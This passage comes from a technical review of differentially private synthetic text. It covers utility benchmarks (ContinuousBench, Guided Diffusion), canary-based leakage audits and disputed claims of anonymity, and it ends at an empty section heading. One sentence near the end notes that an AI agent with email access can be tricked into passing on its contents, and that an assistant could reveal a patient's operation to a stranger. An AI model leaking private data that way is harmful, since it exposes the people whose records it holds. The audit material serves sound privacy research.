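One common test uses the 75,316 medical abstracts mentioned earlier. A small version of BERT, an early Google language model, trains on synthetic abstracts and is scored on how often it correctly predicts the next token in real ones. *Guided Diffusion for Trustworthy Synthetic Text Generation* (Pang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lists the scores of the older methods. Training on the real abstracts gives 34.6% accuracy. The method of Yue and colleagues gives 31.1% at ε = 1 and 33.1% without noise. Private evolution, as Xie and colleagues ran it in 2024, gives 27.9% at ε = 1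 and 28.6% without noise. On these figures, the noise lowers accuracy by at most two points, and both methods score within seven points of training on real abstracts.

In *Harnessing large-language models to generate private synthetic text*, Kurakin, Ponomareva and colleagues (2023) used a generator with eight billion weights to write synthetic versions of film reviews from IMDB, business reviews from Yelp and news stories from AG News. They then trained small classifiers on the synthetic text. These classifiers did about as well as classifiers trained on the real text with DP, and sometimes better. That is an easier standard than training on real text without DP, but it's the relevant one for a developer who has to use DP either way. Fine-tuning the generator with LoRA instead of changing all its weights raised the classifiers' accuracy by up to 11 percentage points.

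Kurakin and colleagues reported that Yue and colleagues' classifiers lost up to 25% of their accuracy on some benchmarks, even when the synthetic text was generated without DP noise.

### Why these tests overstate usefulness

Kurakin and colleagues noticed that GPT-2, the generator in most earlier work, had been pretrained on some of the supposedly private reviews, including some test reviews. They therefore pretrained their own generator, after removing from its training text every passage of 50 or more tokens that also appeared in the three datasets.

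This removed the copies of the reviews, but a model can learn to distinguish praise from complaints using almost any text on the web. *ContinuousBench* (Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues, 2026) examined how much was left to learn. The researchers tested Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with four billion weights, on three of the usual tasks, first with only a prompt and then after training on synthetic or real text. The percentages below are its accuracy.

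| Task | Prompt only | DP synthetic, ε = 10 | Non-private synthetic | Real text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB: positive or negative | 94.2 | 95.9 | 96.4 | 97.0 |
| Yelp: positive or negative | 95.5 | 97.8 | 98.2 | 98.5 |
| Paper reviews: one of five scores | 51.3 | 55.4 | 57.9 | 61.9 |

On the film reviews, a developer who discarded the private data would lose less than three points, so most of the 95.9% score does not come from the private corpus. On the paper reviews, which leave more room for improvement, the DP text produced just under 40% of the gain that real reviews gave.

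A second difficulty is that the generator was often much larger than the model that learned from it. Kurakin and colleagues used a generator with about 70 times as many weights as their BERT classifier. If a large model writes a thousand angry restaurant reviews and a thousand happy ones, a small model will learn something about sentiment from them even if the large one never saw a private review. To know what the private data contributed, a developer would have to compare the synthetic reviews with ones the same generator wrote before its private fine-tuning.

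Testing next-token prediction on medical abstracts has a similar weakness. The small BERT model starts at 0.07% accuracy because its original training did not teach it to predict text from left to right. Most of its later accuracy probably reflects ordinary English and the conventions of medical writing, which a public model can supply. A developer can't tell from a score of 31% whether the model learned any findings from the private abstracts.

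### How ContinuousBench tests for new facts

Liu and colleagues designed ContinuousBench so that a model can do well only by learning from the corpus. The same pretrained model generates the synthetic data and learns from it, so the learner can't gain knowledge from a stronger model. They plan a new corpus every quarter because later models will have today's news in their training data.

One of the two corpora describes invented creatures called Geminon, modelled loosely on Pokémon. A program generated types, abilities, sizes and fighting statistics for 600 creatures, and Google's Gemini models named them and wrote articles about them. Boreling, for example, is an ice type that is 12 metres tall and weighs 52 pounds. The articles are encyclopedia entries, trainers' field notes, accounts of how creatures evolve, and comparisons of two creatures. There are 200,120 articles in total. Each fact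 about 480 of the creatures appears in roughly 200 articles, and the other 120 creatures have one article each.

The other corpus consists of about 200,000 news articles from September 2025, after the models' training had ended. One question was who refereed the cricket match between India and Pakistan on 14 September. At least 648 articles contain the answer, Andy Pycroft. To find the supporting articles, the researchers gave a model one candidate article at a time and counted those that led it to the right answer. They had already dropped about 40% of the questions because Gemini 2.5 Pro could answer them without reading anything. Some of these were easy to guess, such as which company had held a party for the Emmy Awards (Netflix).

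Liu and colleagues argue that a quiz of this kind does not reward the memorisation that DP exists to prevent, because a fact in hundreds of independent records is common knowledge within the corpus. A synthetic version of a hospital's notes would be of little use if it lost the usual symptoms of a disease that hundreds of notes describe. This argument is persuasive as long as the records come from different people and not, for example, from one patient who mentions his operation in two hundred emails.

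### What the models learned

The table gives the percentage of questions that the four-billion-weight model answered correctly. The news column covers questions with at least 200 supporting articles.

| Training | Invented creatures | News |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | 14.1 |
| Real corpus | 96.4 | 70.4 |
| Non-private synthetic corpus | 92.5 | 65.5 |
| DP synthetic corpus, ε = 100 | 3.8 | 25.9 |
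| DP synthetic corpus, ε = 10 | 2.9 | 19.6 |
| Real corpus with DP, ε = 100 | 4.3 | 27.5 |
| Real corpus with DP, ε = 10 | 2.5 | 21.3 |

These figures come from the paper's detailed tables. The main text gives different figures for DP synthetic text, including 13.7% and 3.86% on the creatures, but those look like a mistake because they are exact multiples of the smaller model's scores.

Without DP, the synthetic text preserved about 96% of the gain from the real corpus for the creatures and about 91% for the news. With DP at ε = 10, it preserved only about 2% and 10%. Even at ε = 100, which is very weak privacy, the shares were only about 3% and 21%. The one-billion-weight version of Gemma also did badly at ε = 10, with 1.9% on the creatures and 14.5% on the news. More lenient marking, which counts any reply containing the right answer as correct, raises the larger model's score on the creatures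 at ε = 100 from 3.8% to 6.8%, but it also raises the untrained model's score, to 3.0%.

For the last two rows of the table, Liu and colleagues skipped the synthetic text and trained the model on the real corpus with DP. The model did about equally badly, so most of the loss happens during private training. If the generator had learned the facts but left them out of the synthetic text, training directly on the real corpus would have worked much better. A developer who uses DP-SGD on the final model instead of synthetic data should therefore expect much the same trouble with new facts.

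Private evolution did even worse. Liu and colleagues used the one-billion-weight model to produce 20,000 texts at ε = 10, then trained a copy of the same model on them. The copy answered 0.2% of the questions about creatures, down from 1.0% before training. On the news it scored 9.3%, down from 9.6%. The news score is from the first checkpoint, because further training lowered it. Using a version of the model tuned to follow instructions did not help.

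Voting cannot select the weight of Boreling, an invented creature, if no candidate mentions Boreling. One generated news story describes a Swansea-born Taylor Swift preparing for the Super Bowl. A larger model would write more sensible articles, but it would have no more information about invented creatures.

### How much repetition helps

The news questions differ widely in how many articles support them, so they give some idea of how much repetition private training needs. These are the larger model's scores, in percent:

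| Supporting articles | Questions | No training | Real corpus | DP synthetic, ε = 100 | DP synthetic, ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 or more | 560 | 14.1 | 70.4 | 25.9 | 19.6 |
| 400 or more | 266 | 14.7 | 83.5 | 36.5 | 25.2 |
| 600 or more | 133 | 16.5 | 91.0 | 47.4 | 28.6 |
| 800 or more | 54 | 16.7 | 88.9 | 63.0 | 40.7 |

For the most heavily reported facts, DP text produced about a third of the gain from real articles at ε = 10 and nearly two thirds at ε = 100. The claim in the paper's abstract that DP methods "generally fail" to transfer knowledge is therefore slightly too pessimistic for these facts. However, the last row contains only 54 questions, and 800 articles are 0.4% of the corpus, while few facts about a clinic's patients would appear in so many emails.

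Repetition may not fully explain the improvement, because it was not assigned at random. Big stories differ from small ones in other ways. For example, they may involve people the model already knows. But they are not much easier to guess, since the untrained model's score rises only from 14% to 17%.

Questions about the creatures are probably harder than questions about the news because the creatures' names are invented. A question about Boreling requires the model to link an arbitrary number to a made-up name, whereas the cricket question requires it to link a match to a referee whose name it may have seen before. DP text noticeably conveyed only one kind of fact about the creatures, their classification (such as "Frost Geminon"), and Liu and colleagues think the model could partly infer this from surface patterns.

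As expected, facts from a single article did not survive. On the 120 creatures with one article each, the larger model scored 0.8% after training on DP text, about the same as with no training. This is weak evidence of protection, because training on the real articles raised the score to only 5.0%.

### Why private training loses the facts

The definition of differential privacy allows learning what 200 articles have in common. A noisy count of the articles that call Boreling an ice type would be accurate enough even at ε = 1. The difficulty is finding thousands of such facts at once without knowing in advance what to count.

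Liu and colleagues suspect that gradient clipping causes the generator to learn the style of articles about creatures but little of their content. Passages with unfamiliar names or numbers produce large gradients, and clipping shrinks those the most. The version of clipping in these experiments also rescaled every article's gradient to the same small length, so an article with many unfamiliar details had no more influence than a routine one.

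This would explain why raising ε from 10 to 100 helped so little with the creatures, since a larger ε reduces the noise but doesn't change the clipping. Training a generator with clipping but no noise would test this hypothesis directly.

Batch size may also matter. Liu and colleagues used batches of up to 512 articles from a corpus of about 200,000, so a fact that appears in 200 articles came up about once every two batches on average, while noise was added to every batch. Tan and colleagues used batches eight times as large. The learning rate for the larger generator may also have been too low, because the best value for the creatures was the highest one the researchers tried. They tried higher rates for the smaller generator, and it passed on more knowledge. The larger learner scored 9.0% on the smaller generator's text at ε = 100. Better tuning might therefore raise the scores somewhat,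 though the gap between 9% and 92% is very large.

Larger batches would need even more computation. The private runs already used batches 16 times as large as those in ordinary fine-tuning and took about 5.3 times as many accelerator hours. Private evolution avoids this training, but in the version tested, the model wrote seven paraphrases per text in each of ten rounds, so Liu and colleagues stopped at 20,000 texts.

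Google's VaultGemma shows what DP training can do with far more data and no public pretraining. Google trained this one-billion-parameter model entirely with DP, at ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, and released it in September 2025. By Google's account, it performs about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. Private training can therefore capture knowledge that a huge corpus repeats often enough. A clinic with a few thousand emails has too little data to train a model this way. It has to start from a public model, with the problems that Tramèr and colleagues point out, and hope that its emails repeat facts often enough for the model to learn them.

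### Style and topics

Synthetic text can resemble a corpus well without containing its facts. Liu and colleagues measured this resemblance with MAUVE, a score from 0 to 1 that compares two collections of text by their embeddings. Two separate samples of real articles about creatures scored 0.87 against each other. The larger generator's articles scored 0.83 without DP and 0.73 at ε = 10, while the share of correct answers fell from 92.5% to 2.9%. A developer who looked only at MAUVE would think the DP corpus was nearly as good as the one generated without DP.

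The resemblance score fell more on real news, from 0.74 without DP to 0.43 at ε = 10. The articles about creatures follow a few templates, which are presumably easier to learn from noisy gradients than a month's varied news. So one can't assume that style always survives either.

Çano and Habernal (2025), in *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality*, looked at the writing itself. They fine-tuned five models, with between 3.8 and 14 billion weights, on three corpora. These were interviews about how people had died, Reddit posts about mental health, and summaries of books. The clearest effect was on length. The real interviews averaged 180 tokens. At ε = 1, three of the models wrote interviews averaging 31, 68 and 105 tokens, whereas without DP the same models averaged between 184 and 203. Across these models and all three corpora, DP at ε = 1 made the texts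 between 43% and 83% shorter. (The paper gives the smallest reduction as 77%, but this misreads a ratio: the longer texts were 1.77 times the length of the shorter ones.)

The grammar got worse too. Çano and Habernal scored it as 1 minus the number of errors per token, so higher is better. For the interviews, the three models scored between 0.60 and 0.68 without DP and between 0.52 and 0.60 at ε = 1. The texts also became more repetitive. In the book summaries, the share of distinct word pairs fell from about 0.44 to 0.32. Shorter texts normally repeat fewer pairs, so the real loss of variety may be greater than this drop.

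These experiments probably exaggerate the damage. Çano and Habernal trained with batches of 8 or 16 texts, far fewer than private training needs, and their training sets were small, at 6,000 to about 14,000 texts each. An organisation with little data and modest hardware might well get similar results, but a better-equipped one should be able to improve on them.

The most useful part of the study may be its comparison of two classification tasks. A model trained on the synthetic interviews chose the correct cause of death from 44 possibilities between 84% and 87% of the time at ε = 1, compared with 89% after training on real interviews. Another model had to identify a book's genre from 227 possibilities and was right only 9% or 10% of the time. Its accuracy was between 31% and 40% with synthetic text made without DP, and 47% with real summaries.

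More than 95% of the interviews mention the cause of death by name, so the classifier mostly had to find a word like "malaria". The summaries almost never name the genre, so the classifier had to learn from a few examples of each how a sea story differs from a spy novel. A good result on one classification task doesn't show that DP text will work for another, especially one with many subtly different categories.

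### Guided Diffusion

A method published in October 2026 avoids private training and does better on some of these measures. Pang and colleagues convert each private text into an embedding, use a DP clustering algorithm to find up to 100 noisy centres, and have a public model write texts whose embeddings lie close to those centres. Like a fine-tuned generator, this method can produce an unlimited amount of text.

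A diffusion language model writes the text, starting with only blanks and filling them in over hundreds of steps. At each step, the method samples many ways to fill the blanks and keeps the version closest to the target centre. It then blanks out some words again, choosing those that contribute least to the match and those to which the model assigns the lowest confidence.

Pang and colleagues compared three methods at ε = 1, with 2,000 synthetic texts each and two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream. One task was to predict the score of a review from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference. They measured performance on this task by macro-F1, which gives the five possible scores equal weight, however rare each one is. The other task was to predict the next token in medical abstracts. All figures are percentages.

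| Method | Review scores, LLaDA | Review scores, Dream | Abstracts, LLaDA | Abstracts, Dream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private evolution | 13.3 | 12.5 | 22.2 | 20.5 |
| DP-SGD with LoRA | 20.1 | 29.2 | 25.5 | 25.2 |
| Guided Diffusion | 24.9 | 28.7 | 32.7 | 32.9 |

On the abstracts, Guided Diffusion comes within two points of the 34.6% that real data gives. This is the best result the paper lists for a DP method, but its lead over older work is smaller than it looks in the table. The method of Yue and colleagues reached 31.1% with GPT-2 Large, well above the 25% that DP-SGD reached in this comparison with much bigger generators. Private evolution in its original form scored 27.9%, also higher than in the four rounds that Pang and colleagues ran. Some of the apparent gain may therefore come from using the older methods with models that don't suit them.

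The abstracts also predate the diffusion models and may have been in their pretraining data, as Pang and colleagues acknowledge. Changing ε from 1 to 4 made almost no difference to accuracy. Either the noise at ε = 1 is already harmless, or the result depends little on fine details of the private data. The centres do matter, though, because accuracy fell from 32.7% to 18.0% when the researchers stopped choosing among candidates by their distance from the centre.

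The conference reviews are a cleaner test, since they appeared after the models' release. Guided Diffusion beat DP-SGD by nearly five points with LLaDA. With Dream, the two methods were about level, and the difference was well within the variation between runs. Pang and colleagues give no score for real 2026 reviews, so it is unclear how much of the available gain the synthetic reviews provide. In a separate security test with reviews from 2023, a classifier was right 47.8% of the time after training on real reviews and 39.9% after training on Guided Diffusion text made without privacy noise. If the 2026 reviews behave similarly, turning them into centres and back into text lowers accuracy considerably even without DP noise.

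This method is unlikely to solve the problem of new facts. A centre is roughly an average of many texts, and a hundred averages have no obvious way to record thousands of separate facts about 480 creatures. The public model has to invent the details, as it does when it writes from a list of keywords. The centres can convey the mix of topics and the general style of the texts, and the similarity scores support this. On the abstracts, Guided Diffusion reached a MAUVE of 0.86 with LLaDA, compared with 0.68 for DP-SGD.

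Guided Diffusion is also slow at generating text. It took 2.7 hours on eight graphics processors to produce 2,000 reviews, though private evolution took 12.2 hours with the same model. At Guided Diffusion's rate, 100,000 reviews would take about 1,100 hours on one processor. That is more than half the total time that Xie and colleagues reported for GPT-2 Large, nearly all of which went on private fine-tuning rather than generating text. The comparison is rough because the hardware and text lengths differ, but it suggests that Guided Diffusion needs less computing time for a few thousand texts and that fine-tuning becomes competitive somewhere above 100,000.

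### Choosing a use

DP synthetic text is a reasonable choice for the program that sorts emails by department if there are few departments and their emails differ in obvious ways. Before generating any, the clinic should write a prompt for a good public model and test it on a small set of real emails. If the model already sorts 94% of them correctly, the clinic may not need training data.

Synthetic text can also help developers decide how to train a model, even if the model isn't trained on it. Kurakin and colleagues used it to compare settings for training a classifier. The settings' ranking on synthetic text had a correlation of up to 87% with their ranking on real text, even at ε = 1. *DP-SelFT* (Sha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses DP synthetic text to choose which layers of a model to fine-tune, then fine-tunes those layers on the real data with DP. At ε = 5, this modestly raised the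 average accuracy of a small model, OPT-350M, from 65.0% to 67.3% on four standard language tasks. Both uses only require the synthetic text to be hard or easy in the same ways as the real text.

If the clinic wants invented emails to test new software or to show outsiders what patients write about, topics and tone matter more than facts. Guided Diffusion has the best results for this so far, at least with short English texts. A fine-tuned generator may produce emails that are too short, so the clinic should compare their lengths with those of the real emails. If the results affect what it releases, the clinic should count that comparison in its privacy budget.

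None of these methods is ready to teach a model what the clinic has learned about a new drug. If the clinic already knows which fact it wants to share, such as how many patients on the drug report memory problems, it would do better to publish a noisy count. The clinic has no good DP option yet for sharing knowledge that nobody has thought to ask about, unless hundreds of emails, and perhaps many more, contain the same information.

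## Attacks and audits that test for leakage

Before sharing its synthetic emails, the clinic can test them for leakage with an audit, in which someone on its side acts as the attacker. An audit complements the proof because the ε in a DP guarantee is an upper limit on the privacy loss, while a successful attack gives a lower limit. If the attack does better than the guarantee allows, the software or the calculation probably contains a mistake.

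In most of the audits below, the attacker sees only the synthetic text. These audits suit a clinic that will publish the emails but not the generator. A company that lets customers query its generator has to test the generator too.

### How an audit works

Suppose the auditor writes 1,000 canaries styled as patients' emails and tosses a coin for each one to decide whether it goes into the training data. The clinic then makes its synthetic corpus exactly as it would for release. The auditor scores each canary by how closely the synthetic text resembles it, then compares the scores of the included canaries with those of the canaries left out. The two groups differ only by coin toss, so if the included canaries consistently score higher, the synthetic text reveals which ones the clinic used.

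If the two groups score alike, the clinic still can't rule out leakage. A small audit can miss it by chance. With 500 canaries in each group, an AUC between about 0.46 and 0.54 is indistinguishable from guessing, and with 50 in each group the range is about 0.39 to 0.61. The AUC is also an average, so it can hide a few serious leaks. If the synthetic emails exposed five of the 500 canaries beyond doubt and carried no trace of the others, the AUC would be only 0.505. Auditors therefore also report how many canaries they can identify at a very low false-positive rate.

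Even a large audit that finds no leakage covers only one attack and one kind of canary. A future attack may be more effective, and a real person's email may be easier to recognise than any canary the auditor wrote. Only the differential privacy proof covers attacks and records that nobody has tested.

### Canaries for synthetic text

In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) found that the choice of canary matters a great deal. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, on film reviews, news stories and pairs of short sentences, then had it generate a synthetic corpus as large as each original dataset.

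Meeus and colleagues scored each canary in two ways. First, they trained an n-gram model on the synthetic text. This simple language model predicts each token from the few before it, using counts of how often they occur together. If it gives the canary a high probability, the synthetic text contains similar runs of words. Second, they found the synthetic texts most similar to the canary and averaged their similarity scores. Some canaries score highly because they are ordinary sentences, so the researchers divided each score by its average in reference runs of the whole process.

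Without DP, these attacks reached an AUC of 0.74 on the film reviews, 0.68 on the news and 0.77 on the sentence pairs. The researchers put several copies of each canary into the training data to make leakage easier to study, so records that appear once should be harder to detect.

Auditors who attack a model directly usually plant strange text, such as random words, because the model has to store it almost word for word to predict it. Meeus and colleagues confirmed that stranger planted texts, or canaries, are easier to detect this way, but in synthetic text they are harder to detect. A generator asked for an email to the surgery department will start with something a patient might plausibly write. Even if it has memorised a canary made of random words, it will hardly ever write the first few words, which it would need to do to reproduce the rest.

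Their solution was a canary with an ordinary beginning and a strange ending. In a clinic's data, one might read "I would like to move my appointment on Tuesday because the violet ferry has repealed my knee." The generator will often write the first half anyway, and may then continue with the memorised second half. Among canaries that were equally surprising overall, this design worked better than entirely ordinary or entirely strange text.

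Even so, attacking the text was much harder than attacking the model. A canary had to occur eight times as often in the training data to be as detectable from the synthetic text as it was from the model. Publishing only the text therefore gives some protection, though a developer can't reliably quantify how much.

When Meeus and colleagues fine-tuned the generator with DP at ε = 8, their best attack on the synthetic text fell to an AUC of 0.5, no better than guessing. The formal DP guarantee is much weaker than this result. With Gaussian noise at δ = 10⁻⁵, an ideal attack on a single record could reach an AUC of about 0.88, and the guarantee is weaker still for canaries repeated several times. Either DP training at ε = 8 protects records far better than the guarantee requires, or n-gram counts and similarity scores are too crude to detect the remaining leakage.

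### Stronger and simpler audits

A canary may slightly change the wording of thousands of synthetic texts without appearing recognisably in any of them. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, researchers at Google added up these small changes by fine-tuning a second language model on the synthetic corpus and measuring how much this raised the probability of each canary. They found this attack considerably more sensitive than one based on counts of word pairs, in tests that started with a 12-billion-weight model fine-tuned on the Enron emails and used 3,000 canaries in each group.

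They wrote their canaries by asking a public model for emails at a high temperature, which produces text that is recognisable as email but odd enough for a model to memorise. Because the canaries contain no real person's data, the auditor can read them freely and plant the same one many times. For instance, the clinic could plant some canaries ten times each to find out how exposed Bob would be if he mentioned his operation in ten emails.

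Most of these results are for models trained without DP. They show that an audit based on word counts can miss leakage, but they don't establish how much leakage the same attack would find in a DP corpus.

Another June 2026 method, described in *Phantoms and Disclosures* (Amin, Das and colleagues, 2026), does not use canaries. It randomly splits the real records into two parts, makes synthetic text from one and keeps the other as a control. It then searches the synthetic text for anything that is rare in the real data, such as a phone number belonging to one person, an unusual run of words, or a record whose meaning is very close to that of an unusual real one.

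Synthetic emails sometimes contain the real phone number of a patient in the control group, whose data the generator never received from the clinic. Amin and colleagues call this a phantom disclosure. The generator may have learned the local area code and produced a real number by chance, or the number may have been in its pretraining data from the web. In a set of financial data, 271 of 763 matches with personal information were phantoms, so an auditor who counted every match as a leak would have greatly overstated the risk.

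The control group also makes it possible to estimate ε. If the split is even, each real email starts with even odds of being in the training half. The DP inequality says that seeing the synthetic text can change those odds by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. On average, the share of matches that come from the training half can therefore be at most

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}$$

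which is 50% at ε = 0 and 73% at ε = 1. Suppose the clinic finds 200 real phone numbers in its synthetic emails, each from a different email, with 140 from the training half and 60 from the control. A share of 70% corresponds to an ε of 0.85. After allowing for chance, the method of Amin and colleagues gives 95% confidence that ε is at least 0.46. If the clinic had advertised ε = 0.1, it would have to look for a mistake.

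Amin and colleagues found clear leakage from generators without DP, and their leakage estimates were higher than those from Meeus and colleagues' method. The DP corpora also contained a fair number of real personal details, but most were phantoms, and the estimates of ε were consistent with the DP guarantees.

The audit needs no access to the generator and no extra training runs, but it looks only for the kinds of disclosure that the auditor has specified. A phantom can still cause trouble, because someone whose real phone number appears in a published email about a bowel complaint will get the same calls whether the number came from the training data or from chance. The clinic can prevent this by replacing every phone number in the finished emails with one reserved for fiction. This is post-processing, so it doesn't affect the DP guarantee.

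### Signs of leakage at ε = 0.5

One set of audits seems to contradict this reassuring picture. In *SynBench*, researchers from Imperial College London, the University of Manchester and elsewhere tested DP text generators on nine datasets from medicine, finance and law. They audited with the most unusual real records in each dataset, which are probably the easiest to detect. For each test, they drew 100 private training sets, each with an even chance of including one of these records. They then generated a synthetic corpus from each set and scored that record with n-gram models.

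With private evolution at ε = 0.5, they reported signs of membership in three datasets: PSYTAR (patients' posts about drug side effects), N2C2'08 (hospital discharge summaries) and DMSAFN (financial news). The attack did better than the DP limit allows at false-positive rates between 10% and 20% for the two medical datasets and between 80% and 90% for the financial news. Against generators fine-tuned with DP, it also exceeded the limit on PSYTAR and DMSAFN, but only at false-positive rates of 80% or more.

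These figures would mean the guarantee had failed if they were exact, but they rest on few trials. Of 100 training sets, about 50 include the unusual record and 50 don't. At ε = 0.5 and a false-positive rate of 10%, the attack raises about five false alarms, and the limit allows it to correctly flag about eight of the 50 sets that include the record. Two or three lucky guesses would be enough to exceed that. The researchers also checked whole curves for several datasets and methods, and with so many noisy points, some are likely to land above the limit by chance.

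The overall scores fit this explanation. On PSYTAR, the AUC at ε = 0.5 was 0.58, below the 0.62 that the general DP inequality allows, ignoring δ. It exceeds the limit of about 0.54 for Gaussian noise, but a difference of 0.04 is well within the range of chance with 50 cases on each side. At ε = 4, the AUC was 0.39, which is worse than guessing even though the privacy guarantee was much weaker. This is hard to explain except as noise. Without DP, the attack reached 0.82 on the financial news with a fine-tuned generator, which is far too high to be chance.

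The generator's pretraining can't explain why the attack exceeded the limit. The researchers suggest it might, since the pretraining data may have included some of the "private" records from the web. But the DP inequality holds for any generator, including one that has already memorised the record. If a generator learned Bob's email from the web, its output may resemble the email whether or not the clinic includes it, so pretraining raises the scores in both groups. At most, pretraining could bring the actual leakage closer to the limit, for example if fine-tuning easily makes the generator reproduce a text it had partly memorised. The attack also exceeded the limit on N2C2'08, which the researchers found no sign of in the pretraining data.

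A mismatch in the privacy unit is a more plausible explanation. The discharge summaries average nearly 2,000 tokens, and if a trainer split them, the guarantee would cover only the individual pieces. Splitting cannot explain the result for N2C2'08, though, because each summary casts a single vote in private evolution. It would matter more if an unusual record replaced another record in the training set instead of being added to it, because the guarantee for a swap is only ε = 1.

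A software error is also possible, and finding such errors is one of the main reasons to run audits. But the excess appeared with two quite different methods, so two separate errors would probably be needed to explain it. Chance is the simplest explanation. *SynBench* mentions sampling variation and proposes running more trials and using canaries that no model has seen before.

### What pretraining does to the scores

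Pretraining casts more doubt on the usefulness of DP text than on its privacy. *SynBench* reports that about 9.5% of the records in PSYTAR, a dataset that requires a data-use agreement, appear word for word in RedPajama, a public web corpus that resembles the training data of the Llama models used in the study. Private evolution did unusually well on PSYTAR. One classifier scored 61% after training on text generated at ε = 4, compared with 42% for always guessing the most common label and 82% after training on real posts. On a collection of refugee cases with no detected overlap, no classifier trained on DP text did significantly better than guessing the most common outcome.

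Those two datasets differ in many other ways, so the researchers also ran a controlled test with OLMo 2, whose pretraining data is public. In one dataset of sentences from scientific papers about cancer, about half the training sentences were in OLMo 2's pretraining data. As they increased the share of sentences from the pretraining data in the private corpus, classifiers trained on the synthetic text improved by up to 3.4%. This modest effect could decide a close comparison between two methods, and it is another reason to test on material newer than the generator.

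On the PSYTAR dataset, a classifier trained on DP synthetic posts was more vulnerable to membership inference than one trained directly on the real posts with DP at the same ε. The attacker had access to the classifiers themselves. This result is consistent with the DP guarantee, because models with the same ε can leak different amounts. One possible reason for the difference is that a generator has to learn how the posts are written, which requires more information than choosing a label. One dataset can't establish a general rule, but a developer who needs only one classifier shouldn't assume that making synthetic data first is safer.

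### Quotations in cluster summaries

Summaries of chatbot conversations can leak much more obviously than synthetic emails. Mehta (2026), in *CanaryBench*, generated 3,000 artificial conversations on 24 topics and planted canaries (invented email addresses, phone numbers, postal addresses and short phrases) in about 60% of them. A program sorted the conversations into 54 clusters, 52 of which contained canaries. When the cluster summaries quoted example conversations, at least one canary appeared in the summaries of 50 of those 52 clusters.

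The 96% figure for clusters depends heavily on how many conversations contained a secret. With canaries in 60% of them, almost any few quotations will include one. Only 51 of the 1,835 planted canaries, about 3%, appeared in the summaries. The risk to the person behind any one conversation was therefore much lower than 96%, although a company that publishes dozens of such summaries would very probably expose somebody.

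Mehta then published summaries only for clusters with at least 25 conversations and used a program to delete anything that looked like an email address, phone number, postcode or canary. No canaries appeared in the published summaries, but these changes reduced the number of published clusters from 54 to 32.

This is weaker evidence for the safeguards than it appears. The deletion program had patterns for the canaries, so the test partly measured whether it could find strings it had been told to look for. Mehta also applied both safeguards together, and the deletions probably account for most of the result, because a minimum cluster size does not stop a summary from quoting someone in a large cluster. The test counted only exact matches, so a summary that described "the developer from Palo Alto" who posted about a new company on a certain day would have passed. In addition, 25 conversations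 may come from fewer than 25 people.

It is better not to quote conversations at all. A list of keywords is safer, but a rare name could still become a keyword unless a mechanism such as Urania's noisy counts prevents it.

### Disputed claims of anonymity

Many companies call their synthetic data anonymous without having a DP guarantee or testing it with a serious attack. *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2026) examines the similarity tests that about half of the leading vendors of synthetic tables rely on exclusively. The vendor measures how close the synthetic records are to the training records, and the data passes if they are no closer than real records that were not used in training.

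These tests usually compare an average or a fifth percentile, so they can overlook the people most at risk. Suppose 4% of a clinic's synthetic records are copies of real patients' records, each with one digit changed. A test for identical records misses them, and because they make up less than 5% of the data, the fifth percentile can still look fine. Publishing the test results can also leak private information, because the vendor calculates them from the private data without adding noise.

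Ganev and De Cristofaro propose judging anonymity by attacks rather than similarity tests. They match an attack to each of the three risks listed in European guidance on anonymisation. The auditor compares releases made with and without a person's record to test whether that person can be singled out. The auditor uses membership inference to test whether records about the same person can be linked, and uses attribute inference to test whether facts about someone can be inferred. The auditor should have access to the generator if customers do, since many vendors now sell a model that can produce any number of datasets. Ganev and De Cristofaro conclude that DP can provide enough protection against all three risks in suitable circumstances, while similarity tests cannot.

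The paper deals with tables, where each row usually describes one person. In a corpus of emails, the same conclusion holds only if the privacy unit covers everything about a person.

Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026), in *Privacy Is a Claim, Not a Property of Synthetic Data*, searched papers from three major conferences in 2024 and 2025 for synthetic data and statements about privacy. At one of them, ICML 2025, only a small minority of the papers that used synthetic data supported their privacy claims with a formal guarantee or an attack. The search used fixed rules and did not test whether the data was unsafe, so it measures how researchers support their claims, not how often people's data leaks.

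They argue that looking for visible copies will regularly miss leakage, because a synthetic corpus can reveal that someone's record was in the training data without repeating any of it, and the experiments of Meeus and colleagues support this argument. They recommend that anyone who calls synthetic data private should say which attacker they have in mind and what that attacker could learn, in a form that others can test.

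### Whether memorisation is the right thing to worry about

A more basic objection is that this work addresses a minor threat. Mireshghallah and Li (2025) argue in *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* that researchers pay far too much attention to models that repeat their training data. They reviewed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from 2016 to 2025 and found that 92% dealt with either memorisation or cryptographic protection for users' chats. Because the figure combines these two subjects, it doesn't show how much of the research is about memorisation alone.

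They are more worried about harms that need no memorisation. Chatbot providers may keep conversations for years, and a court can order them to keep even those that users have deleted. An AI agent with access to someone's email can be tricked into passing on its contents. A model can guess where a person lives from a harmless-looking photograph. In one of their examples, ChatGPT's research tool found the name of a person's cat in a comment hidden in a web page's code. Many websites use such details to verify people who have forgotten their passwords.

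Zhao and colleagues would reply that repeating text word for word is only the most visible form of leakage. The two papers largely agree on this point, and it counts in favour of DP because DP also limits the subtler traces that reveal a person's diagnosis or that their record was in the data. The objection is much more serious for a developer who declares a synthetic corpus private after searching it for long copied passages and finding none.

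Mireshghallah and Li are right that DP training doesn't address most of the dangers on their list. The clinic can give outside developers a DP corpus instead of real emails, which removes one way the emails could leak, but it still has the originals on its own servers. If it later gives an AI assistant access to the mailbox, the assistant could reveal Bob's operation to a stranger, however small the ε of the synthetic emails.

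## Comparisons with filtering, deduplication and plain rewriting

The clinic could also skip DP and clean up or paraphrase its emails before training on them. These methods usually cost less than private training and keep more of the original text, but none comes with a privacy guarantee. Brief searches for papers from 2025 onwards found no study that tests DP synthetic data, filtering and deduplication side by side. *Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, comparing several protections on the same medical records. Five of its six authors work at OpenAI, which makes both the scrubbing program and the best rewriting model in the test.

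### Six ways to train on the same records

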